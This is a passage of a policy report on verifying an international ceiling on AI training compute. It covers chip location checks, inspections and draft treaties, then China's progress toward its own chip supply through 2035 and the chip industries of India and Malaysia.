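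The ceiling could still be useful even if a cluster stayed hidden. At the speed Scher's group assumes, 1,000 H100s would break the training ban in under twelve days, but they would need about four months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than three years to reach 10²⁶. GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model to exceed roughly 10²⁵. A small secret data centre could therefore repeat the training of older models long before it could produce one more advanced than the frontier, unless its researchers also found much better algorithms. AI chips also typically last only a few years, so the hidden stock would shrink if inspectors kept control of new production, and the risk from undeclared chips would be greatest in the early years.

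### Confirming where a chip is

After a chip leaves the factory, an inspector can check in person that its serial number matches the register and that it works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes such inspections as ready for use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors can be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and check the identity of the people showing them around. They also suggest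 asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, because smugglers could not return chips they had already smuggled out.

A chip could also help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a question, the chip signs the answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

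maximum distance = signal speed × delay / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the answer 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. The chip could be in Malaysia but not in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore. A slow answer is less informative, because network congestion could cause the delay. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

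The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that if someone extracted it, another device could respond from the approved location while the chip was used elsewhere. The check is of little use for chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be switched on to respond.

Researchers disagree about how soon location checks could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could introduce them in about a year, using security features that chips already have, and rate them highly effective. But they class the method as novel, by which they mean that export enforcers do not yet use it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a version able to resist a capable government would take two to five years, while weaker versions would take months. Current chips lack the tracking software, and an owner could refuse to install it.

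Much of this disagreement comes from assuming different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, and a check can do that even if a few experts can beat it. Checks on a shared ceiling have to work against governments that can pay laboratories to take chips apart. Nvidia has announced that some cloud customers must use its location software, and the proposed Chip Security Act would require tracking. These measures could provide useful experience in countering smugglers, but neither would show that the United States could trust data from a chip in a Chinese military data centre, or that China could trust data from one on an American base.

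### Training spread over many sites

Even a perfect register of chips would not show how they were being used. MIRI's draft provides for inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of selected work to check whether the owner had honestly described how the chips were being used. If none of these checks gave enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

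The inspectors' task is demanding. On Scher's figures, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million such hours in a thirty-day month:

280,000 / 7,200,000 ≈ 3.9%

To rule out a banned run in a given month, inspectors would need to account for more than 96 percent of that month's computing. If the owner could spread the run over a year, inspectors would need to account for more than 99.5 percent of the year's computing.

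A developer could also divide the training among several places. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, and they recommend tracking individual chips instead of relying on finding data centres. They suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside it but a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the data exchange that training needs. This method requires access to the building but not to the owner's code.

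MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, even in different buildings. Splitting up the chips would therefore not make a large training run legal, though it might make the run harder to find. A developer could spread 1,000 H100s across 63 sites, with no more than sixteen at each. The draft would ban research into training methods that make this kind of splitting easier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that cheats with small secret data centres would still prefer to use large monitored ones, because most of the compute is there. Reviewing the training done at monitored sites could therefore expose some cheats.

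Better hardware could reduce the need for on-site inspections. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. But they say most of the methods they studied need years of research. Until that research is done, a limit on computing power would rely heavily on inspectors at the sites.

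### Secrets and the power of the inspectors

Inspectors who can detect cheating can also learn things that companies and armed forces want to hide. Under MIRI's draft, a developer would have to show inspectors its training code and data before a training run above 10²² operations. The inspectors could not take storage devices or data away, and sensitive sites could use more automated monitoring and give foreigners less access. Armed forces might still refuse to have their data centres inspected, and special treatment for those sites would leave a gap in the checks where a rival suspected cheating.

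The draft provides for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, within 24 hours of the council's decision and up to twenty times a year in each country. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. Each government would still have its satellites, spies and informants. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but it would not show whether the site contained chips.

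Other members would have less protection. A university in France that wanted to train a model above 10²² operations would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body would pass all the information it gathered to Washington and Beijing. If either government bombed a data centre, the council would review the attack afterwards, but the consensus rule would apparently let the attacker block a finding against itself. France, India or Brazil would therefore have good reason to ask for a council seat before signing. Adding seats would protect them but create more vetoes.

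Miotti's treaty avoids giving two countries this authority, but only by leaving inspection to later talks. An independent agency with its own right to inspect could be fairer than either arrangement, but Washington and Beijing would have to accept inspections they could not veto.

### Ending the ceiling

Neither draft explains in detail how the restrictions would end. Miotti would let the future agency lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that people could build and use human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, including years of success in solving safety problems, broad agreement that the methods work, and an internationally monitored development project. They leave the exact terms open, partly because nobody yet knows what a convincing solution would look like.

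That is a reasonable excuse for not naming a date, but the draft also gives no test that would require the council to lift the ban. Because the council needs consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely. It might do so if it was behind when the ban began and expected to fall behind again. The country that wanted to resume could wait, or it could withdraw and lose its chips. A government that expected this deadlock might refuse to sign, or hide some hardware in case the agreement collapsed.

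Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify higher thresholds, then raising them in steps as developers met each condition. They could do this at the yearly conferences Miotti proposes, or at the reviews held every three years under MIRI's draft. Negotiators would still have to decide who judged the evidence, and whether one government could overrule the judges.

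## China's progress towards its own supply of AI chips, to about 2035

Chinese companies can design AI chips and make the processors without TSMC, but in 2026 they still depended on foreign chipmaking machines and on stocks of foreign memory. Other governments can use chips to bargain with Beijing only while China needs something they can withhold. Memory will probably lose its bargaining value first, around 2030, and EUV machines last, in the mid-2030s or later. A shared ceiling already needs China's consent, because Chinese fabs can supply far more chips than a banned training run would use.

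### How SMIC makes 7nm chips without EUV

SMIC makes Huawei's processors with immersion DUV machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water lets the optics focus a wider cone of light, which raises NA to about 1.35. With k₁ at 0.28, close to the practical minimum, the Rayleigh criterion gives

0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres

The densest wires on a 7nm-class chip are about half the width of the narrowest lines SMIC's machines can print in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits the pattern for one layer between two or more masks, a method called multiple patterning. With two masks, the first prints every second line. The fab etches those lines, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. If the second exposure lands a few nanometres out of place, wires can touch and ruin the die.

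Small errors add up over the 34 lithography steps in ASML's estimate for DUV, compared with nine for EUV. If each step spoils 1 percent of the dies:

- 34 steps: 0.99³⁴ ≈ 71% of dies survive
- 9 steps: 0.99⁹ ≈ 91% of dies survive

If each step spoiled 2 percent, the figures would be 50 and 83 percent. The extra steps also occupy machines that could be printing other wafers. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's 7nm yield below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

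A single yield figure can mislead, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, with D defects per square millimetre and a die area of A,

yield ≈ e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies made with the same process would work. Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres. On the same assumption, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent, but they leave each chip with less silicon for calculation.

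SMIC's process is still improving. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown of a new Huawei phone chip found denser circuits, but that the chip is still much less efficient than foreign rivals. Epoch estimates that this process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 percent denser than N+3.

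### Capacity at SMIC

Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below will rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this estimate conservative. They also describe fabs that they believe Huawei owns, which could eventually produce more than SMIC.

Huawei's AI chips use only a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity. A wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 35 percent yield, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s at two dies each. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If all of them were 950s, they would require 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. Even if the yield were half as high, they would use only a sixth of SMIC's advanced capacity.

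Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. This applies to China's smaller AI chip designers, which compete for production lines that also make Huawei's chips and phone chips. SMIC has little room for them. Its fabs, including those for older chips, ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. The company's profit suggests that high costs at 7nm have not stopped it from expanding, though sales of older chips and state support help cover those costs.

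### CXMT and the memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit on Huawei's AI chip production. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, the Chinese memory maker CXMT has three DRAM fabs that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned fabs could take the total past 600,000. Almost all of that capacity makes ordinary memory. As of November 2026, no Chinese company could produce HBM in volume.

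CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, one generation behind the newest type, to Chinese chip designers. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* gives a yield of 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. At 25 percent, CXMT must make 2.8 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

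CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because its customers have few alternatives. Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, and Huawei and three other designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent. People familiar with CXMT estimate that it is three to five years behind the leading memory makers, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

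### Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei

Epoch compares the total computing power of the AI chips that Huawei and Nvidia produce each year. It first estimates how much memory each company can get and how many chips that memory can equip. It then converts the chips into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's speed at 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Huawei's Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100.

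Epoch's middle estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 percent of its estimate of 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's total is no more than 6 percent of Nvidia's.

| Scenario | Huawei, H100 equivalents | Nvidia, H100 equivalents | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | 23 million | Under 4% |
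| 2026, Chinese-made HBM only | About 0.12 million | 23 million | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | Nearly 100 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | Held at its 2028 level | 12–18% |

The 2030 figure is a rough calculation that assumes China will start processing 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Even on those assumptions, Huawei would make less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

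Epoch also divides the gap into the amount of usable memory and the computing power that each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

As Huawei's memory shortage eases, South Korea should gain less leverage by withholding high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's processors fall further behind, and the Dutch ban on exports of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines continues to hold them back.

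Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is the first Huawei chip that should come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. The gap in speed can grow even if the lag in years stays the same. At 4-bit operations, Nvidia's best chip is about 7 times as fast as Huawei's in 2026 and should be about 17.5 times as fast in 2027.

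A year earlier, Blablová and Rahman had found for Epoch that the gap was narrowing. At 16-bit operations, China's best chip had gone from a tenth of the speed of its Western rival in 2018 to a third. The two comparisons use different operations, so they do not measure a single trend. But the 910C in the earlier comparison benefited from dies made at TSMC, which Huawei cannot count on for later chips.

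Huawei hopes to make up for SMIC's larger transistors by stacking one processor die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It plans to use this in phone chips first and in an Ascend chip in 2030. It aims to fit as many transistors into a given area by 2031 as a 1.4nm process would. Chinese packaging companies are experienced, and China can still import many of the machines needed for stacking. But both dies in a stack must work, and a large AI chip is much harder to cool than a phone chip. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack dies in 2028, using more advanced ones than Huawei's.

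Huawei may be ahead of part of Epoch's timetable. In September 2026 it moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Launching earlier does not give Huawei more memory, though. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the current 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

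Epoch's measure also ignores software, so it probably overstates Huawei's position. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and returned to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. But Huawei can link thousands of its chips into one system, which could make up for some of the lost speed on suitable work. Epoch's ratio leaves out China's smaller designers as well as American ones such as AMD and Google, so it does not compare the two countries' total output.

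### Why SemiAnalysis expected fewer chips

Patel and colleagues, like Epoch, put Huawei's 2025 output at around 800,000 chips. But in September 2025 they forecast about 300,000 for 2026, a fifth of Epoch's estimate for that year.

| Source of memory for 2026 chips | Patel and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made HBM | 250,000–300,000 chips | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM left from 2025 | Almost none | 430,000 |
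| HBM smuggled during 2026 | Excluded | 80,000 |
| Slower memory instead of HBM | Excluded | 750,000 |

Epoch's and SemiAnalysis's forecasts of Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) agree closely, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because Epoch takes its forecast of CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis. Both forecasts could be too high if CXMT's yield stays near 25 percent.

Half of Epoch's total comes from the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950 that Epoch believes uses a slower type of memory. Patel's group had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR to process the user's prompt, the first stage of producing an answer, when memory speed matters less. The chips add useful capacity but are poor substitutes for HBM chips in other work. According to Patel, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if HBM had not been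 scarce.

### Chinese chipmaking machines

Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, began producing immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2026. It planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML shipped 131 such machines in 2025. The Chinese machines still contain some Japanese parts, and late deliveries from domestic suppliers have delayed production, according to Herald Business' *China begins producing DUV lithography machines, sending semiconductor equipment stocks tumbling*.

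If they worked well, twenty machines could print about 35,000 7nm wafers a month, assuming 60,000 exposures a month each and 34 exposures a wafer. But analysts at JP Morgan warned that producing a few machines does not show that they can print accurately and reliably over thousands of wafers. A related Chinese machine that SMIC tested was designed for 28nm chips but could make 7nm or 5nm chips through multiple patterning, according to IBTimes UK's *China's DUV Breakthrough Triggers ASML Sell-Off as Homegrown Tools Enter Production*.

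China is further along with other kinds of equipment. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* reports a Bernstein Research forecast that Chinese toolmakers' share of China's market for wafer equipment will rise from 28 percent in 2026 to 52 percent in 2028. These are shares of new sales, so most machines in Chinese fabs could still be foreign. Many of the foreign machines will need foreign parts and servicing into the 2030s, so the MATCH Act's servicing restrictions would matter even if China bought no more machines from ASML.

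### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by then, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). The team included former ASML engineers who worked under false names. Huawei coordinates the wider project, which involves thousands of engineers.

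Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the builders took parts from older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at auction. Salvaged parts can equip a prototype but are not enough to produce dozens of machines. The prototype's main weakness is its optics. A Chinese institute has directed EUV light through an optical system, but its mirrors are less accurate and consistent than those from Zeiss.

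The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Neither date is for mass production. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to develop a machine for volume production within the next decade.

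ASML's history supports that caution. In 2007 its demonstration machines used light sources of about 10 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Chips made with EUV first went on sale twelve years later, in 2019. The same interval from early 2025 would take China to 2037. China might be faster because it has hired people who helped build ASML's machines. But ASML could buy from Zeiss and hundreds of other specialist suppliers, while China has to reproduce much of that network.

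The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex has shown a 15-watt light source that it hopes to commercialise in three to five years. ASML was using 250-watt sources in volume production by 2018. Langdao also appears to measure the source's power where the light is created, before the optics lose some of it, so the source may be weaker than ASML's early ones.

### Two paths to 2035

On the slower path, China makes millions of AI chips a year but remains three or more years behind. CXMT solves much of the memory shortage around 2030, but SMIC still relies on DUV because the first Chinese EUV machines are too slow or unreliable for mass production. In 2035, foreign governments could still deny China the best chips, but they could not prevent it from having a large AI industry.

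On the faster path, the EUV prototype produces working chips by 2028 or 2030, Chinese fabs install production machines in the early 2030s, CXMT's yield approaches SK Hynix's, and LogicFolding works on large dies. Even then, Huawei would have to increase its output by 46 percent a year from 2030 to match Nvidia's projected 2028 output by 2035. This assumes Huawei makes 15 million H100 equivalents in 2030, the middle of Epoch's most optimistic case. If Nvidia's output grew by 20 percent a year after 2028, Huawei's would have to grow by 89 percent a year to match it in 2035.

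Some differences between the paths should be visible by about 2030.

| What to watch | Slower path | Faster path |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM3E yield at the end of 2027 | Below 50% | Close to 70% |
| Chinese DUV machines in 2028 | Mostly printing 28nm and older chips | Printing 7nm chips in volume at SMIC |
| Ascend 970, due in 2028 | Late, or scarce because of memory | On time, with Chinese-made HBM |
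| EUV prototype by 2030 | Light and test patterns | Working chips, and more machines under construction |
| First stacked Ascend, due in 2030 | Delayed, or available only in small numbers | Hundreds of thousands of chips |

The slower path seems more likely through 2030, because nearly every current estimate supports it. There is much less evidence about the years after that. New American licences for HBM or better chips could narrow the gap without any Chinese breakthrough, while a ban on servicing could widen it.

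China can make its consent necessary for a ceiling without catching up with Nvidia. About 990,000 of the chips in Epoch's 2026 estimate use memory that Chinese companies could supply. Together they have roughly the computing power of 500,000 H100s, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s could break MIRI's proposed training limit within two weeks.

### What China wants from foreign suppliers and from limits on AI

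In the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, according to Patel and colleagues. They did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This fits the evidence that memory was the immediate shortage. One of Reuters' sources said the EUV project aimed to make advanced chips entirely with Chinese technology.

*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes observers who called the move to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls. Beijing has an interest in saying so, because the claim makes the controls look pointless, but its spending on fabs and chipmaking machines makes the claim credible. An offer of foreign chips might slow that work but probably would not persuade China to stop.

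China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports human control of AI and says all countries should have equal rights to develop it. It opposes forming groups that exclude other countries and using technological monopolies to cut off supplies. In November 2023 China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but neither document limits compute.

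The principle of equal rights suggests that China would find some limits easier to accept than others. A single limit on training runs would apply equally to China and the United States and stop the leader from moving further ahead, whereas a freeze on the number of chips would preserve America's larger stock. China would have more reason to accept the limit on training runs if it expected to stay behind, and less if it expected to have its own EUV machines within a few years.

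## India, Malaysia, Indonesia, Russia and Nigeria, to 2056

At the end of 2026, none of these five countries can make an advanced AI processor, the memory packaged with it or the lithography machines used to produce it. The chipmaking countries could secure their own supply, or deny chips to China, without most of the five signing an agreement. Malaysia is the nearest to an exception, because Chinese companies can rent computing power in its data centres. India is the most likely of the five to become a necessary party by 2056. A shared ceiling would involve all five, because any country with a megawatt of electricity to spare could host enough chips to exceed it.

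### India's first fabs

India's most advanced working chip line runs at 180nm in a state laboratory, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world*. The government has approved twelve commercial projects worth about $17 billion. Nine are packaging plants, which assemble and test chips made elsewhere, and five of these are in production. The other three are fabs, and none has opened. The table lists eight of the twelve.

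| Project | Product | Planned volume | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tata and Powerchip, Dholera | Chips at 28nm to 110nm | 50,000 wafers a month | From mid-2028 |
| SiCSem, Odisha | Silicon-carbide power chips | 60,000 wafers a year | From 2027–28 |
| Crystal Matrix, Dholera | Micro-LED displays | 72,000 square metres of panels a year | From about 2029 |
| Micron, Gujarat | Packaged memory | Hundreds of millions of chips in 2027 | Since February 2026 |
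| Kaynes, Gujarat | Power modules | 6.3 million chips a day | Since March 2026 |
| CG Semi, Gujarat | Car and industrial chips | 300 million a year | Since July 2026 |
| Tata, Assam | Car and telecoms chips | 48 million a day | Under construction |
| 3D Glass Solutions, Odisha | Stacked modules, some for AI | 13,200 modules a year | From August 2028 |

The Odisha packaging plant comes closest to what an AI chip needs, but its 13,200 modules a year are very few compared with the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

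Dholera is the only one of the three fabs that will make ordinary silicon chips. Tata Electronics is building it for about $11 billion with Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry. Financial Express' *Equipment to make up about half of Tata Electronics' $11-bn chip fab* reports that machines will start arriving in 2027 and that the government expects operations in mid-2028, about eighteen months later than first planned. The fab may also start with an older process than planned. Hsiao (2026), in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, says it will begin with 90nm, which is decades old. Even 28nm, the most advanced process Tata has announced, will be about seventeen years old by 2028. Cars and power supplies use many chips made with such processes, but nobody could build a competitive AI processor with them.

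The Dholera fab's machines would matter more to a ceiling on chip supply than its first products. Chipmakers normally print 28nm chips with immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses for its 7nm processors. Once the fab has such machines, inspectors would need to count them and check what they print.

India could not easily run Tata's Dholera fab against its suppliers' wishes. About 300 of Tata's graduate recruits are training at Powerchip's fab in Taiwan (The New Indian Express, *Tata Electronics’ Dholera fab, Assam packaging plant on track*, 2026), and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical will supply the photoresist (Asianet Newsable, *Tata Electronics Accelerates Dholera Semiconductor Fab Development*, 2026).

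### India's designers and its two plans

India has about a fifth of the world's chip designers, according to *Future of India’s Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from the government think tank NITI Aayog. Many of them work in the Indian offices of foreign companies. If all of India's designers stopped work, TSMC could still make every chip whose design was finished, so supply would hold up for a year or two. New designs would then arrive late, and training replacements would take years. These designers are India's best claim to be a necessary party to an agreement today, but the claim is weak because the Indian government controls neither their employers nor most of the designs.

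The Indian government has published two different ideas for its chip industry. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wants India to make 3nm chips by 2032 and 2nm chips by 2035, according to Outlook Business' *India Targets 2nm Chip Manufacturing by 2035 Under Semicon 2.0*. NITI Aayog advises against joining the "catch-up game" in foundry work. It suggests a single fab at 14nm to 7nm for strategic needs, and wants India to become one of the world's top three centres for packaging. Its roadmap, with the slogan "Becoming Indispensable, Not Imitative", in effect proposes to make India a necessary party to an agreement without reaching the leading edge.

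NITI Aayog's advice looks more realistic. TSMC took eleven years to get from 28nm to 3nm, and India would have four years from the opening of Dholera. Even if India met the 2035 target, 2nm would be ten years old. NITI Aayog estimates that India needs $135 billion to $180 billion of investment over ten years, which is less than TSMC plans to spend in Arizona alone. The estimate includes $45 billion to $60 billion from the government. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second chip programme worth $13.2 billion, less than a third of the $45 billion minimum, according to The Tribune's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with a budget of Rs 1.27 lakh crore*.

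India may gain influence sooner as a customer. NITI Aayog projects Indian demand for chips of $206 billion in the financial year 2035, about 13 percent of a world market of $1,547 billion. The Indian figure is probably high, because it assumes growth of 19 percent a year. India imports 90 to 95 percent of the chips it uses, so its government has more reason to join an agreement that secures supply than to threaten one.

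India leans towards the United States on chips. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February 2026, and the electronics ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, has spoken of "resilient collaboration with trusted partners who share our values" (CIOL, 2026). India also has chip partnerships with the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the Netherlands and Germany. But NITI Aayog's vice-chairman, Ashok Kumar Lahiri, calls growing dependence on imported "black-box technologies" one of the country's biggest strategic risks, and he doesn't exempt technologies from friendly countries. India would probably resist a rule that let another government decide what computing power it could have.

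### How long a newcomer takes

Three countries have tried on a large scale to catch up with the leading edge, and two have succeeded. The table uses 2019 for processors because TSMC and Samsung became the first to sell chips made with EUV that year. Both companies had already been close to the leading edge for some years, so the totals for processors are upper limits.

| Industry | Starting point | Reached the leading edge | Years |
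|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, memory | National plan, 1977 | Early 1990s | About 15 |
| South Korea, processors | National plan, 1977 | 2019 at the latest | Up to 42 |
| Taiwan, processors | Pilot plant, mid-1970s | 2019 at the latest | Up to about 43 |
| China, processors | Founding of SMIC, 2000 | Not by 2026 | More than 26 |

TSMC took no more than 32 years from its founding in 1987 to reach the leading edge. Counting from the opening of Dholera, India would get there by about 2060 if it matched TSMC's pace, or in the early 2040s if it matched South Korea's in memory chips. China's record suggests that a country can spend heavily for decades without reaching the leading edge, although China, unlike India, has lost access to EUV machines.

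A newcomer can also license a process instead of developing one. Japan's Rapidus, founded in 2022, licensed IBM's 2nm technology and plans mass production in 2027. If Rapidus succeeds, India's target for 2035 will look more realistic, but if it can make only prototypes, the case for NITI Aayog's cheaper plan will be stronger.

The cost of entry has risen enormously. Taiwan's government put $100 million into TSMC's first foundry. NITI Aayog now puts the cost of a 3nm fab at more than $15 billion, with four to five years before it produces anything. If that cost grew by 11 percent a year, the historical rate that Thompson and Spanuth estimated, a leading fab would cost about $65 billion by 2040:

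15 × 1.11¹⁴ ≈ 65

The rate may not continue, but a late start is likely to be an expensive one.

India could get an advanced fab sooner by persuading TSMC to build one there. TSMC's first Arizona fab took a little over four years. The Indian government would then have authority over the fab long before Indian companies had the skills to run one. TSMC could still stop production by withdrawing its engineers, so an agreement would need India in addition to all the parties it already needed.

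Of the five countries, only India seems to have a plausible route to a leading-edge fab by 2056, and even India probably won't have an Indian-owned one by then. India has a better chance in advanced packaging because the plants cost less and companies already package simpler chips there. Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw also describes the chip programme as a 20-year roadmap, which fits this history better than his dates for 3nm and 2nm.

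### Malaysia's packaging plants

Malaysia does 13 percent of the world's chip testing and packaging, according to its second finance minister in Bernama's *Malaysia Must Act Now To Lead As Regional Hub For Next-Gen Semiconductors*. If every Malaysian plant closed, the rest of the world would have to package about 15 percent more chips to make up for them:

13 / 87 ≈ 15%

That might take a year or two, and carmakers would suffer more than AI companies, because most of this work is on ordinary chips, while TSMC and its partners package most AI processors in Taiwan. Malaysia doesn't yet have to be part of an agreement to secure the supply of AI chips.

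Malaysia's government wants the country to do more valuable work in the chip industry. Under its National Semiconductor Strategy, it is offering at least 25 billion ringgit (about $5.3 billion when announced) in support and aims to train 60,000 engineers, according to Digital News Asia's *Malaysia unveils 3-phase US$5.3bil National Semiconductor Strategy to strengthen position*. In the first phase, it is seeking 500 billion ringgit of investment, much of it in packaging, chip design and manufacturing (MIDA's *Govt wants semicon sector to move up value chain from OSAT forte*). It also aims for 14 percent of the world chip market by 2029, according to Bernama, nearly double Malaysia's present share.

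Malaysia aims to do 7 percent of the world's advanced packaging by 2035, and this is its most relevant target for AI. TechNode Global reports that the government and industry are putting about $47 million into research by five local companies, one of which designs chips for high-bandwidth memory. That money can fund research and pilot lines but not a large factory. If foreign companies build the factories, Malaysia could matter to the supply of AI chips by the late 2030s.

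### Malaysia's data centres and their customers

Data centres make Malaysia important sooner. It has approved 385.7 billion ringgit (about $96 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia tightens scrutiny of data centres* (2026), though reports often describe this as investment the country has attracted. *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 projects approved by a government task force was operating. Those 27 leave out most of the country's approved projects, which total 117 according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

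Malaysia has more data-centre capacity under construction than Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam combined, and Google plans to invest another $15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028 (The Jakarta Post's *Google unveils $15b data center investment in Malaysia* (2026)). Limits on electricity and water may slow this growth. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has warned about both (Malay Mail's *OECD says Malaysia’s data centre boom brings growth but few jobs* (2026)). Data centres could use about 31 percent of Malaysia's electricity by 2035.

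Malaysia presents itself to investors as neutral, and its science minister has praised its "neutral geopolitical position" (The Vibes' *MOSTI pushes Malaysia towards high value semiconductor future with advanced packaging drive*). But it buys its best chips from American companies. When the United States began requiring licences for them in November 2026, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The government also promised to tell data centres not to serve companies that the United States had blacklisted.

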